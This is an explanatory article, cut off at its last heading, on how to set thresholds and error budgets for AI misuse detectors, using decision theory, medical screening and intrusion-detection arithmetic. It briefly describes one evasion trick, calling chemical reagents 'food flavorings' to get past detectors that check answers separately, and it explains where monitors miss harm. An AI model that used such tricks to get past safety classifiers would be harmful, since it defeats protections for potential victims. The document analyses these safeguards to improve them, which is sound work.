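# Error budgets when a safety intervention is triggered by an imperfect detector

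## How a detector decides when a safeguard applies

Companies that run AI chatbots guard them against misuse in two steps. First, a detector, which is any system that scores requests, answers or both for signs of harm, checks all the traffic. An intervention, which costs more, follows only when the score is high: the chatbot refuses, a weaker model answers instead, or a person reviews the conversation. Intervening selectively makes sense because harmful requests are rare, so nearly all of the effort of refusing or reviewing everyone would go to people who meant no harm. But every detector makes mistakes, which deny answers to some harmless users and give them to some attackers. An error budget limits how many mistakes of each kind a system may make, and how much it may spend, over a stated period or volume of traffic.

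Spam filters and medical screening programmes work the same way. The vocabulary comes largely from the older fields of medicine, radar and running large websites.

### From score to intervention

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how a certain toxin acts on the body. A detector gives the question a score, which is higher the more the text resembles the harmful examples in the detector's training data. The system then compares the score with a fixed threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the intervention applies. Otherwise, the user gets the answer and never learns of the check.

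A detector can check the model's answer as well as the user's question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the detectors that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The detector scores the question alone, then keeps scoring as the model writes, a batch of tokens (fragments of words) at a time, so a flag can cut an answer off partway. It evaluates the answer together with the question because attackers had learned to exploit detectors that checked each separately. In one such attack, the model refers to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which makes the answer look innocent by itself. On Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable line of public models, the checks also cover files, search results and stored memory (Anthropic, *Why Claude switched models in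 your conversation with Fable models*), so text that the user never typed can trigger them.

People have to choose the threshold, since the score alone does not determine it. Decision theory gives a rule for choosing it that weighs how bad a false alarm is against how bad a miss is.

### Who pays for an intervention

A user whose request is refused gets no answer and sometimes has to pay for the request. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic would not charge for the input of a request that it blocked before any output. Anthropic has since begun billing for such blocks in three categories, including biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It chose the categories in which its detectors raise the fewest false alarms, but it still charges users whom they wrongly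 flag there.

A fallback is gentler because it sends the flagged request to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer, though possibly a worse one. How much worse depends on the question. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a downgrade triggered by the question "What is protein?" A weaker model can answer that, so the harm was mostly annoyance. A downgrade harms a drug designer far more, and Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology research.

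Human review takes staff time, and the user loses access in the meantime. Under *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's rules for developers, suspicious activity beyond a certain level can lead to a temporary loss of access. If a business has not given each of its own users a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the entire business, including users who did nothing suspicious. Safeguards can also interrupt AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its monitor will sometimes pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some that do not appear directly related to cybersecurity.

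When the safeguard should have intervened but didn't, the harm falls on different people, the victims of an attack that the answer made easier. The company that sets the threshold therefore bears only part of the harm from either error, which gives outsiders a reason to care where the threshold is set.

### Counting the errors

An exchange is either harmful or harmless, and the detector either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of which are harmful. Its detector flags 95% of the harmful exchanges and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

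| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 (correct flags) | 5 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 (false positives) | 998,900 (correct passes) | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,095 | 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

Six rates describe this table, and they differ in what they divide by:

- Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the detector flags: 95 / 100, or 95%.
- The miss rate is the share of harmful exchanges that it lets through: 5 / 100, or 5%. It always equals one minus recall.
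- The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags: 1,000 / 999,900, or 0.1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are truly harmful: 95 / 1,095, or about 9%.
- The base rate is the share of all traffic that is truly harmful: 100 / 1,000,000, or 0.01%.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly: 1,095 / 1,000,000, or 0.11%.

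The counts are invented, but a false positive rate near 0.1% is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues tuned several of their detectors to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Even when a detector catches 95% of the harm and passes 99.9% of the harmless traffic, its precision is low. About ten of every eleven exchanges it flags are harmless, because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by almost ten thousand to one. The same detector's precision changes if the base rate does.

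A company can read the flag rate from its logs. The false positive rate is harder to measure because someone has to establish which flagged exchanges were harmless. When harm is rare, the two rates are nearly equal (0.11% and 0.10% in the table), and people confuse them. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system had a flag rate of 0.05%, which they define as the proportion of queries refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the same 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The confusion makes little difference at this base rate, but it would matter on a service where attackers made up a large part of the traffic.

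Deciding which exchanges are harmful is a harder problem. The table takes the 100 harmful exchanges in its top row as given, but in practice a written policy defines them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines false positives as cases where classifiers (its word for detectors) "fire on out-of-scope content". Virology is in scope for Fable 5, so when a vaccine researcher's question is sent to a weaker model, that is a correct flag under this definition but a false positive under the table's. The announcement also uses the term more broadly, for legitimate biology users whose questions the company blocked. Comparing published false positive rates therefore requires checking which definition each one uses, because a detector with a low rate under the narrow definition can still turn away many harmless people.

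### Moving the threshold

The scores of harmful and harmless exchanges overlap, partly because a toxicology student and a poisoner can type nearly the same sentence. A threshold could separate the two groups without error only if every harmful exchange scored higher than every harmless one. With overlapping scores, any threshold leaves some harmless exchanges above it and some harmful ones below. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into correct flags and some correct passes into false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

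We can estimate the trade-off between the two errors by assuming that each group's scores follow a bell curve, that both curves have the same width, and that their centres lie about 4.7 standard deviations apart, which reproduces the figures in the table. Lowering the threshold until the false positive rate reaches 1% raises recall from 95% to about 99%. The service then catches four more harmful exchanges but flags 9,000 more harmless ones, over 2,000 for each extra catch. Raising the threshold until the false positive rate falls to 0.01% cuts false positives from 1,000 to 100 but increases misses from 5 to about 15, so each extra miss spares only about 90 harmless users. Because the trade-off changes with the threshold, choosing a threshold requires some view of how much harm each error does.

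The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for every possible threshold. Radar engineers developed it during the Second World War to judge how well operators told aircraft from noise. A perfect detector would reach the top left corner, where it flags every harmful item and no harmless ones. A detector that guesses at random stays on the diagonal. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

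For chatbot safeguards, the area under the curve can mislead. The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 100%, but a service with the traffic in the table would already flag 10,000 harmless exchanges at 1%, so only a small region at the far left is useful. Two detectors with equal areas can perform very differently there. Precision also can't be read from the curve, because it depends on the base rate, which is on neither axis.

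*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cybersecurity detectors that Anthropic sets to trigger on requests it knows are probably benign. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, accepting more false positives in return for fewer misses. The margin covers many requests that Anthropic classes as low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, along with some ordinary work like debugging.

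Shifting the threshold moves a detector along the same curve, reducing one kind of error while increasing the other, whereas retraining the detector may improve the curve and reduce both. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology detector, retrained it, and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. It also checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. These results are some evidence of a better detector, but without miss rates from before and after the change, it is impossible to tell how much of the reduction came from better discrimination and how much from a narrower margin.

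### What an error budget is

The term "error budget" comes from site reliability engineering, Google's discipline for keeping large online services running. Google's *Embracing Risk* argues against aiming for perfect reliability, because each further improvement costs more and users stop noticing. The managers of a service agree on a reliability target, and the gap between that target and perfection is the error budget, which determines "how unreliable the service is allowed to be within a single quarter." If the target is to serve 99.999% of queries successfully, the budget is a failure rate of 0.001%. A fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries fail uses a fifth of it. Developers may release new features while some budget remains. Once it runs out, they stop releasing features and work on making the service more resilient.

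Google presented error budgets as "a tool for managing risk" at an engineering conference in 2015. They appealed partly because they replaced haggling with an agreed number when developers wanted to release quickly and reliability engineers wanted them to slow down. AI companies face a similar dispute between staff who hear from users about needless refusals and staff who worry about a single answer that should not have been sent.

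A detector's error budget sets three limits. One caps false positives, say at 1,000 per million exchanges. Another caps misses, say at 5 of every 100 harmful exchanges. The third caps cost, which includes both running the detector on all the traffic and the interventions themselves. With a given detector, a company can tighten the cap on misses only by loosening the cap on false positives. To tighten both, it needs a better detector, which usually takes more computing. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers did well against attacks but exceeded the other two limits. By Anthropic's account, they cut the success rate of test attacks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues, who built the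 successor, write that the added refusals and cost limited how far the company could deploy the system.

The analogy with websites is imperfect because a detector's misses are harder to count. A web server records its own failures, so Google can count them automatically. A missed harmful exchange looks the same in the logs as a harmless one, so nobody can tell directly how much of the miss budget has been used. Misses also differ in severity. Google makes a similar point about an address book, where a profile picture that fails to load is a nuisance, but showing one user's private contacts to another can justify taking the whole service down. Counting all misses equally would likewise hide the difference between a vague answer and a working weapon recipe.

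### When a detector triggers another detector

The cost limit explains why many systems use a cascade, in which a cheap detector screens everything and passes suspicious items to a more expensive one. A score above the first detector's threshold only escalates the exchange to the second, so the user loses at most a moment. Anthropic compares this step to passing a request up to a manager. The system refuses only if the score from the second detector is also above its threshold.

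In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the first detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers the model already computes as it writes. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of all exchanges, and the system marked 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. If the probe had triggered refusals by itself at the same threshold, the system would have refused about 110 times as many exchanges.

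In some systems, detection and intervention overlap. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra models have a detector that pauses a response midway and sends it to a separate reasoning model, which allows or withholds it. The pause is an intervention that the user may notice, and the reasoning model is a second detector.

Each of the two thresholds in a cascade is set to meet a different part of the error budget. For an earlier version of their system, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attack examples, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second detector. They set the second threshold according to the refusal rate they were willing to accept. The second detector can correct the first stage's false positives with a little extra computing, but it can't correct misses because it never receives those exchanges.

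## Decision theory: where to set the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues set the second threshold of their cascade by deciding how many refusals they would accept. That method gives no reason why refusing 0.1% of harmless conversations is acceptable and refusing 1% is not. Decision theory provides one by measuring every outcome on a single scale of loss. For each exchange, the company compares the expected loss from intervening with the expected loss from doing nothing, and the threshold is where the two are equal.

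### Deriving the rule

Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, given its score. The costs depend on four more quantities:

- H is the harm that a harmful exchange does if nobody intervenes.
- e is the share of that harm that the intervention prevents, from 0 to 1.
- B is the cost of intervening on a harmless exchange, such as a student's lost answer.
- A is the cost of intervening on a harmful exchange, such as a reviewer's time.

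The costs can be measured in any unit, as long as it is the same for all of them. In the examples below, one unit is the cost of one needless refusal.

If the company does nothing, a harmless exchange costs nothing and a harmful one costs H, so the expected cost is pH. If it intervenes, a harmless exchange costs B. A harmful one costs A plus the harm that still gets through, which is (1 − e)H. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

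(1 − p)B + p[A + (1 − e)H] < pH.

Moving the terms with p to the right leaves (1 − p)B < p(eH − A). The left side is the expected loss to harmless users, and the right side is the expected harm prevented, less what the intervention costs. Solving for p gives the rule: intervene when

p > B / (B + eH − A).

The rule applies only if eH is greater than A. Otherwise the intervention does at least as much harm as it prevents, so it is not justified even when an attack is certain.

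An intervention that prevents less harm needs stronger evidence to justify it. For a refusal with B = 1, A = 0 and H = 100, the threshold is about 1% if the refusal prevents all of the harm. If attackers can still get half of the benefit from a search engine, e falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to about 2%.

The threshold lies below 50% whenever the intervention prevents more harm than a false positive causes. Anthropic's safety margin, which covers requests that are probably benign, is consistent with this rule. For Gmail's spam filter, a false positive is worse than a miss. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, explains that Gmail users mind losing an important email far more than deleting some spam. Gmail's engineers therefore accepted a miss rate of 0.1% to bring false positives down to 0.05%. Bursztein recommends tolerating more rejections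 of legitimate owners in account recovery, where a mistake can hand an account to a hacker.

A company with several interventions can compare them in the same way. Suppose H is 10,000. A refusal causes a harmless user a loss of 1 and prevents all of the harm, while a fallback causes a harmless user a loss of 0.1 and prevents 80% of the harm. (These numbers are invented, although researchers have begun to measure real ones.) The fallback beats doing nothing once p exceeds about 0.001%. Refusing instead adds 0.9 to a harmless user's loss and prevents another 2,000 of harm, so it beats the fallback once p exceeds about 0.045%. The fallback is the best choice between those two probabilities.

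*NEXUS* (2026) assigns a penalty to each action a guard for AI agents can take: 0 for allowing a plan, 0.1 for revising it, 0.3 for asking for confirmation and 1 for blocking it. On its synthetic validation data, 25 weightings of the errors all led to the same thresholds, because the guard's other signals fired on every unsafe plan regardless of the thresholds. Penalties affect the outcome only when the scores of harmful and harmless items overlap, as they do in real chatbot traffic.

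### The same rule in machine learning and medicine

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, assigned a cost to each of the four possible outcomes and chose the action with the lowest expected cost. If correct decisions have zero cost, his threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a miss. In the notation above, e = 1 and A = 0, so the rule becomes p > B/(B + H). Elkan's example is a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

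His full formula also accounts for harm from correct decisions. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply it to a model that estimates a patient's risk of ovarian cancer. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors detect and treat, 5 for needless surgery and 0 for a healthy patient left alone. Surgery is therefore worthwhile above a risk of 5/(5 + 95 − 15), or about 6%. In the notation above, B is 5, H is 95, and the 15 is the sum of A and the harm that treatment fails to prevent.

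Elkan warns that people often measure these costs from inconsistent starting points. A widely used German loan dataset assigns a cost of 0 to denying a bad customer a loan and 1 to denying a good customer one. But the bank has the same cash after denying either loan, and the lost profit of 1 is already counted when a good customer repays a loan. A company pricing a safeguard could similarly count the same harm twice if it charges H for every miss and also credits itself with H for every catch.

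Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a treatment threshold in 1975 and developed it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write it as 1/(1 + benefit/harm) in *The threshold model revisited* (2018). The benefit is what a sick patient gains from treatment, eH − A in the notation above, and the harm is what a healthy patient loses, B. Substituting these gives B/(B + eH − A) again.

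Treatments often harm sick and healthy patients equally, in which case A equals B and the threshold simplifies to B/(eH). *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. Human review of chatbot conversations fits this formula when its main cost is staff time, which is about the same for every user.

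The 1980 paper added the option of ordering a test before deciding. The doctor withholds treatment below one threshold, treats immediately above a higher one, and orders the test in between, where it is worth its cost and risk. For a chatbot, the test could be a second detector or a human reviewer.

*Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of models that screen for autism, provides a rough check of the formula on data. It reports which threshold minimised the weighted total of errors for different weights on a miss. When a miss counted as much as a false positive, the best threshold was 0.48, against 0.50 from the formula. When a miss counted twice as much, it was 0.34, against 0.33, and at five times it was 0.14, against 0.17. At ten times the gap was wider, 0.02 against 0.09, but recall and precision barely changed between thresholds of 0.14 and 0.02, so the exact choice within that range hardly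 mattered.

### From a probability to a score

The rule needs a probability, and a detector's score usually isn't one. Converting the score requires the base rate, written π below, and the likelihood ratio, L. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a score is among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the odds of harm as

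p/(1 − p) = [π/(1 − π)] × L.

In terms of odds, the rule is to intervene when p/(1 − p) exceeds B/(eH − A). Combining the two gives a threshold for the evidence itself:

L > [(1 − π)/π] × [B/(eH − A)].

The first bracket measures how rare harm is, and the second compares the costs. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the first bracket is 9,999. The table below sets B = 1, e = 1 and A = 0. Its last two columns use the earlier example of 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, with the same bell curves for the scores.

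| H | Threshold for p | Required likelihood ratio | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | about 100 | 420 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | about 1 | 9,000 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | about 0.1 | 30,000 | 0.2 |

If a harmful answer is as bad as 100 needless refusals, the company should refuse only when the detector's score is at least about 100 times as common among harmful exchanges as among harmless ones.

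At H = 10,000, before the detector scores anything, the expected loss from answering is almost the same as the expected loss from refusing. A typical batch of 10,000 exchanges contains one harmful exchange, which adds a loss of 10,000 if answered, and 9,999 harmless ones, which add a loss of 1 each if refused. Any score that is more likely given a harmful exchange than given a harmless one therefore justifies refusing.

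At H = 100,000 the company should refuse by default and answer only when the score is at least ten times as common among harmless exchanges as among harmful ones. If the detector crashes, the service should stop answering until the detector works again, whereas at H = 100 it should keep answering. A working detector would still let 97% of harmless users through, because most of them get scores that attackers almost never get.

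Choosing the threshold that makes the fewest errors amounts to setting H equal to B. The required likelihood ratio is then 9,999, and the same detector would refuse only about 8 harmless users but miss 34 of the 100 harmful exchanges. In a cancer example from Wynants and colleagues, the threshold with the fewest errors was 31%, at which the model missed 12% of cancers, compared with 2% at the threshold based on the relative harms of the two kinds of error. Other statistical targets also weight the two kinds of error implicitly. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found that a filter for harmful prompts had its highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at a threshold of 0.60. It warns that such a threshold may not minimise the harmful answers that reach users at an acceptable refusal rate.

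When a detector reports its score as a percentage, that percentage depends on how common harm was in its training data. Elkan derived a correction for changes in this base rate, which works as long as harmful and harmless items each keep the same distribution of scores. Suppose half of a detector's training examples were harmful, and it gives an exchange a 90% chance of being harmful. The starting odds were even, so the odds of 9 to 1 come entirely from the evidence. In traffic where 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, the same evidence implies a probability of about 0.09%. That is far below the threshold at H = 100 but above it at H = 10,000.

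The scores also need to be calibrated, meaning that about 9% of the exchanges given a 9% risk are harmful. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the area under the ROC curve unchanged. But a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would then hear that his risk was 4%, and might decline a biopsy.

### Why different users need different thresholds

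The likelihood-ratio rule depends on the base rate, so the same score can justify a refusal for one group and an answer for another. Suppose H = 10,000 and B = 1 for everyone, and that 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful among the general public, 1 in 1,000,000 among researchers whose identity the company has checked, and 1 in 100 among accounts with a history of attempted misuse. The required likelihood ratios are then about 1, 100 and 0.01. With the bell curves used above, the company should flag about 0.9% of harmless exchanges from the public, 0.04% from the researchers and 8% from the suspicious accounts.

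A single threshold for all three groups would refuse too many researchers and too few of the suspicious accounts. Programmes that give verified users looser safeguards follow this logic. The harm from errors can also differ between groups. A refusal may set a vaccine researcher back a day, which is a reason to loosen the safeguard further, but an expert could also do more damage with a dangerous answer. Attackers have a reason to join the trusted group, so its base rate stays low only if the company's checks are hard to fool.

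Medicine has the same issue. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the best cutoff for a test depends on how likely the disease was before the test, so models that treat a test's error rates as fixed, such as Pauker and Kassirer's, recommend too little testing.

### Setting a budget without pricing the harm

A company may be able to agree on how many harmless users it will refuse without agreeing on how harmful a miss is. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) fixed the chance of wrongly rejecting a true hypothesis, then showed which observations should lead to rejection so that the test rejects as often as possible when a specified alternative is true. For a detector, the hypothesis is that an exchange is harmless, and rejecting it means intervening. The company would therefore maximise recall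 within a fixed false positive budget.

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, intervening on the observations with the highest likelihood ratios until the false-positive budget runs out gives the highest recall that budget allows. Flagging a particular score uses budget in proportion to how common that score is among harmless exchanges, and adds recall in proportion to how common it is among harmful ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore the recall gained per unit of budget.

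The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any other rule that uses the same budget. Exchanges that both rules flag count equally for each, so only those flagged by one rule and not the other matter. Those flagged only by the likelihood-ratio rule have ratios at or above its cutoff, and those flagged only by the other rule have ratios below it. Both sets use the same amount of budget, so the other rule can't catch more harm.

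The Neyman-Pearson lemma requires neither H nor the base rate. Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two errors to the investigator. They compared it to the old problem of how many judges' votes it should take to convict a prisoner, which depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine and on how dangerous released criminals are. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues tuned detectors to the same refusal rate and then compared how many attacks each caught.

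A company can also set a limit on misses and then minimise false positives within it. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which studies language models that screen requests, defines risk as the share of attacks missed and utility as the share of benign requests that pass. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes how to choose a threshold that keeps a monitor's error risk within limits, either on average or with high probability.

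A fixed false positive budget doesn't account for how common attacks are. If attacks become a hundred times more common, a company with such a budget keeps its old threshold, even though each flag is now far more likely to be correct. The lemma also assumes a single known alternative. Neyman and Pearson showed that when there are several, the best region for detecting one may not be the best for another. Attackers use many methods, so the detector that catches the most of last month's attacks within its budget may be a poor choice against new ones.

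### When a detector is worth running

A company could do without a detector by answering everyone or by refusing everyone. A detector is useful only if it beats both. Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to check this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), which compares medical prediction models by their net benefit. Net benefit counts the correct catches and subtracts the false positives, after converting them into the same unit:

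net benefit = catches − false positives × B/(eH − A).

Vickers and colleagues compare calculating net benefit to working out a wine importer's profit, which requires converting euros into dollars first. The exchange rate is the number of needless interventions worth accepting for one catch. Never intervening has a net benefit of zero because it produces no catches and no needless interventions. Always intervening catches all the harm but flags every harmless case.

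The table below applies the formula to the same 1,000,000 exchanges, for a detector that catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 1,000 harmless ones. As before, B = 1, e = 1 and A = 0.

| H | Detector | Always intervene | Never intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −105 | −199,880 | 0 |
| 100 | 85 | −9,899 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 94.9 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 95.0 | 99.0 | 0 |

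Using the detector is better than either switching it off or refusing everybody when H is between about 11 and 200,000. At H = 5, the false positives do more harm than the catches prevent, so the company should switch the detector off. At H = 1,000,000, the five misses do more harm than refusing everybody would.

A detector beats never intervening if its recall divided by its false positive rate exceeds the likelihood ratio required by the threshold rule. It beats always intervening if its miss rate divided by the share of harmless exchanges it lets through is below that required ratio. This detector beats both policies when the required ratio is between 0.05 and 950.

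A detector that does worse than "always intervene" may only need a lower threshold. At H = 1,000,000, the required likelihood ratio falls to about 0.01. With the same bell curves, the detector would refuse about 8% of harmless users and miss almost no harmful ones. Its net benefit would be 99.9, compared with 99.0 for refusing everyone. The calculation also has to subtract the cost of running the detector, just as Vickers and colleagues subtract the burden of a medical test from its net benefit.

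### Can a catastrophe have a price?

This approach requires a value for H, and the most serious objection to it is that nobody can give a credible value for an answer that helps someone build a weapon. There is little history from which to estimate how often such an answer would lead to an attack, and no agreed way to compare mass deaths with students' lost answers. Even in medicine, where the harms are far more familiar, Wynants and colleagues write that reliable data on costs are rarely available. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) treat a missing cost as a reason not to decide. They gave language models decision problems with one or both costs removed, and counted a response as correct if it named the missing cost and chose no action.

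A live service does not have that option. Every request gets either an answer or an intervention, so leaving the decision open means answering. Any threshold the company picks also implies a price. Rearranging the rule for a probability threshold t gives

H = [A + B(1 − t)/t] / e.

With e = 1, A = 0 and B = 1, a threshold of 1% implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, and a threshold of 0.01% implies that it is 9,999 times as bad. If H were infinite, the threshold would be zero and the company would have to refuse everything, because no score rules out harm, so a company that answers any questions is acting as if H were finite.

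When the detector outputs a score, the calculation starts from the likelihood ratio at the threshold. For the detector that flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges and catches 95% of harmful ones, that ratio is about 31 if the bell-curve assumption holds. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the company is acting as if one miss were as bad as about 330 needless refusals. A company that distrusts the bell curves could get a rougher estimate by testing nearby thresholds. If it would not accept one more miss to spare 90 harmless users, and would not flag 2,000 more harmless users to catch one more harmful exchange, it is treating one miss as equivalent to somewhere between 90 and 2,000 needless refusals.

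H is an average over all harmful exchanges, most of which lead to nothing, so a value of 330 is compatible with treating a catastrophe as far worse. If one in a million harmful exchanges ended in disaster and the rest had no effect, the same threshold would imply that the disaster is as bad as 330 million refusals. Considering the disaster's severity and probability separately helps to distinguish disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. One person may want a lower threshold because they think the disaster would be worse, and another because they think it is more likely.

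The value of H implied by a threshold is a useful check on whether a company can defend that threshold, but it does not show that the value is right. The threshold may have come from a software default or a limit on complaints, without anyone considering the harm. To calculate the implied value, the company also needs to know the base rate and how much of the harm a refusal prevents. If the true base rate in the example were 1 in 1,000,000, the implied value would be about 33,000 instead of 330. If the refusal also prevented only a tenth of the harm, the value would be ten times higher again.

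Another objection is that expected cost is the wrong measure when a single loss could be fatal. *Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026) models a system that either acts on a task or passes it on. Acting brings a small gain on most tasks and a large loss on rare fatal ones. Qian derives a threshold from the costs, as above, and calls it "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant." But for any fixed miss rate, the expected loss grows in proportion to the size of the disaster, so a large enough disaster outweighs every gain. If one loss can wipe out everything and the detector can't distinguish some fatal tasks from safe ones, repeatedly acting on such tasks eventually leads to ruin.

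Qian proposes either limiting the damage that one mistake can do or reducing the miss rate as fast as the potential loss grows. In the model, the resources needed to keep detection running rise only with the logarithm of the loss, provided that more evidence can be gathered about each task. An attacker who asks a single short, ambiguous question may leave no more evidence to gather, so limiting the damage is the safer remedy for a chatbot.

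A company that can't agree on how many false positives to accept for each true case can still agree on limits. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for the smallest and largest number that people would tolerate, and then testing the model across that range. Someone who would accept 16 unnecessary operations to find one ovarian cancer should set a threshold of about 6%, while a more cautious person might go down to 1%. The chatbot in the examples would refuse 0.04% of harmless users if a miss is considered as bad as 100 refusals, and 3% if it is considered as bad as 100,000. A detector that better separated harmful from harmless exchanges would narrow that gap, because the choice between those ratios would affect fewer exchanges.

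## Probability: rare harms and repeated checks

A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends partly on how rare harm is. It is easy to overlook this and assume that a detector with 95% recall, which catches 95% of harmful exchanges, is also right 95% of the time when it raises a flag. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

### What a flag is worth as harm gets rarer

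Bayes' theorem gives precision from the base rate π, the recall r and the false positive rate f:

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

The top of the fraction is the share of all traffic that is harmful and flagged. The bottom adds the share that is harmless and flagged. The table below applies the formula to 1,000,000 exchanges, with recall fixed at 95% and the false positive rate at 0.1%.

| Base rate | Harmful exchanges | Correct flags | False positives | Precision |
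|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 0.095% |

The number of false positives hardly changes between rows because nearly all the traffic is harmless in every row. The number of correct flags falls in proportion to the base rate. A flag from this detector always multiplies the odds of harm by 950 (recall divided by the false positive rate). That is strong evidence, but if the odds were one in a million before the flag, they are still less than one in a thousand after it.

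Higher recall barely improves precision when harmful exchanges are rare. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, catching every harmful exchange would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 16%. For half of all flags to be correct, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson (1999) applied this arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He explains the fallacy with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. A journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000.

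Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with a few dozen workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The network produces about 1,000,000 log records a day. Attackers attempt two break-ins a day, and each affects about 10 records, an estimate he took from an earlier study of such logs. Intrusions therefore account for 20 records in a million, or 1 in 50,000.

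If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 1 harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches just 70% of intrusions, the figure falls to 58%, so a large drop in recall reduces precision only a little. A higher false positive rate reduces it far more. Axelsson treats each group of 10 records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector raises about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Precision is then about 2%, and Axelsson expects that nobody will care any more when the alarm goes off.

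One officer might have time to check 100 alarms, but Axelsson worries that after a run of false ones the officer will start to ignore them all. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people who monitor power stations, paper mills and ships. These studies suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false.

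Axelsson compared published tests of real detectors with his target of 70% recall and at most 1 false alarm per 100,000 events. Several had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. The detectors he classed as anomaly-based, which flag whatever is unusual for a user or machine, all missed the target by at least a factor of ten. The best of the others came close, though one of them was tested on simulated traffic. Axelsson suspected that this test understated the rate of false alarms because its harmless traffic varied too little.

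He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector more than the ability to recognise attacks does. He also recommended judging the number of false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to catch. On this network, a false alarm rate of 0.1% of harmless events means 50 false alarms for every real one.

The inputs are guesses, as Axelsson acknowledges, and a network under heavier attack could tolerate a higher false positive rate. The argument also has the least direct evidence where it depends most on human behaviour. But the arithmetic holds wherever harmless events vastly outnumber harmful ones. It also means that a detector's record on unflagged traffic is almost no evidence of its quality, since a detector that never raised an alarm on Axelsson's network would classify about 99.998% of the records correctly.

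### When low precision is acceptable

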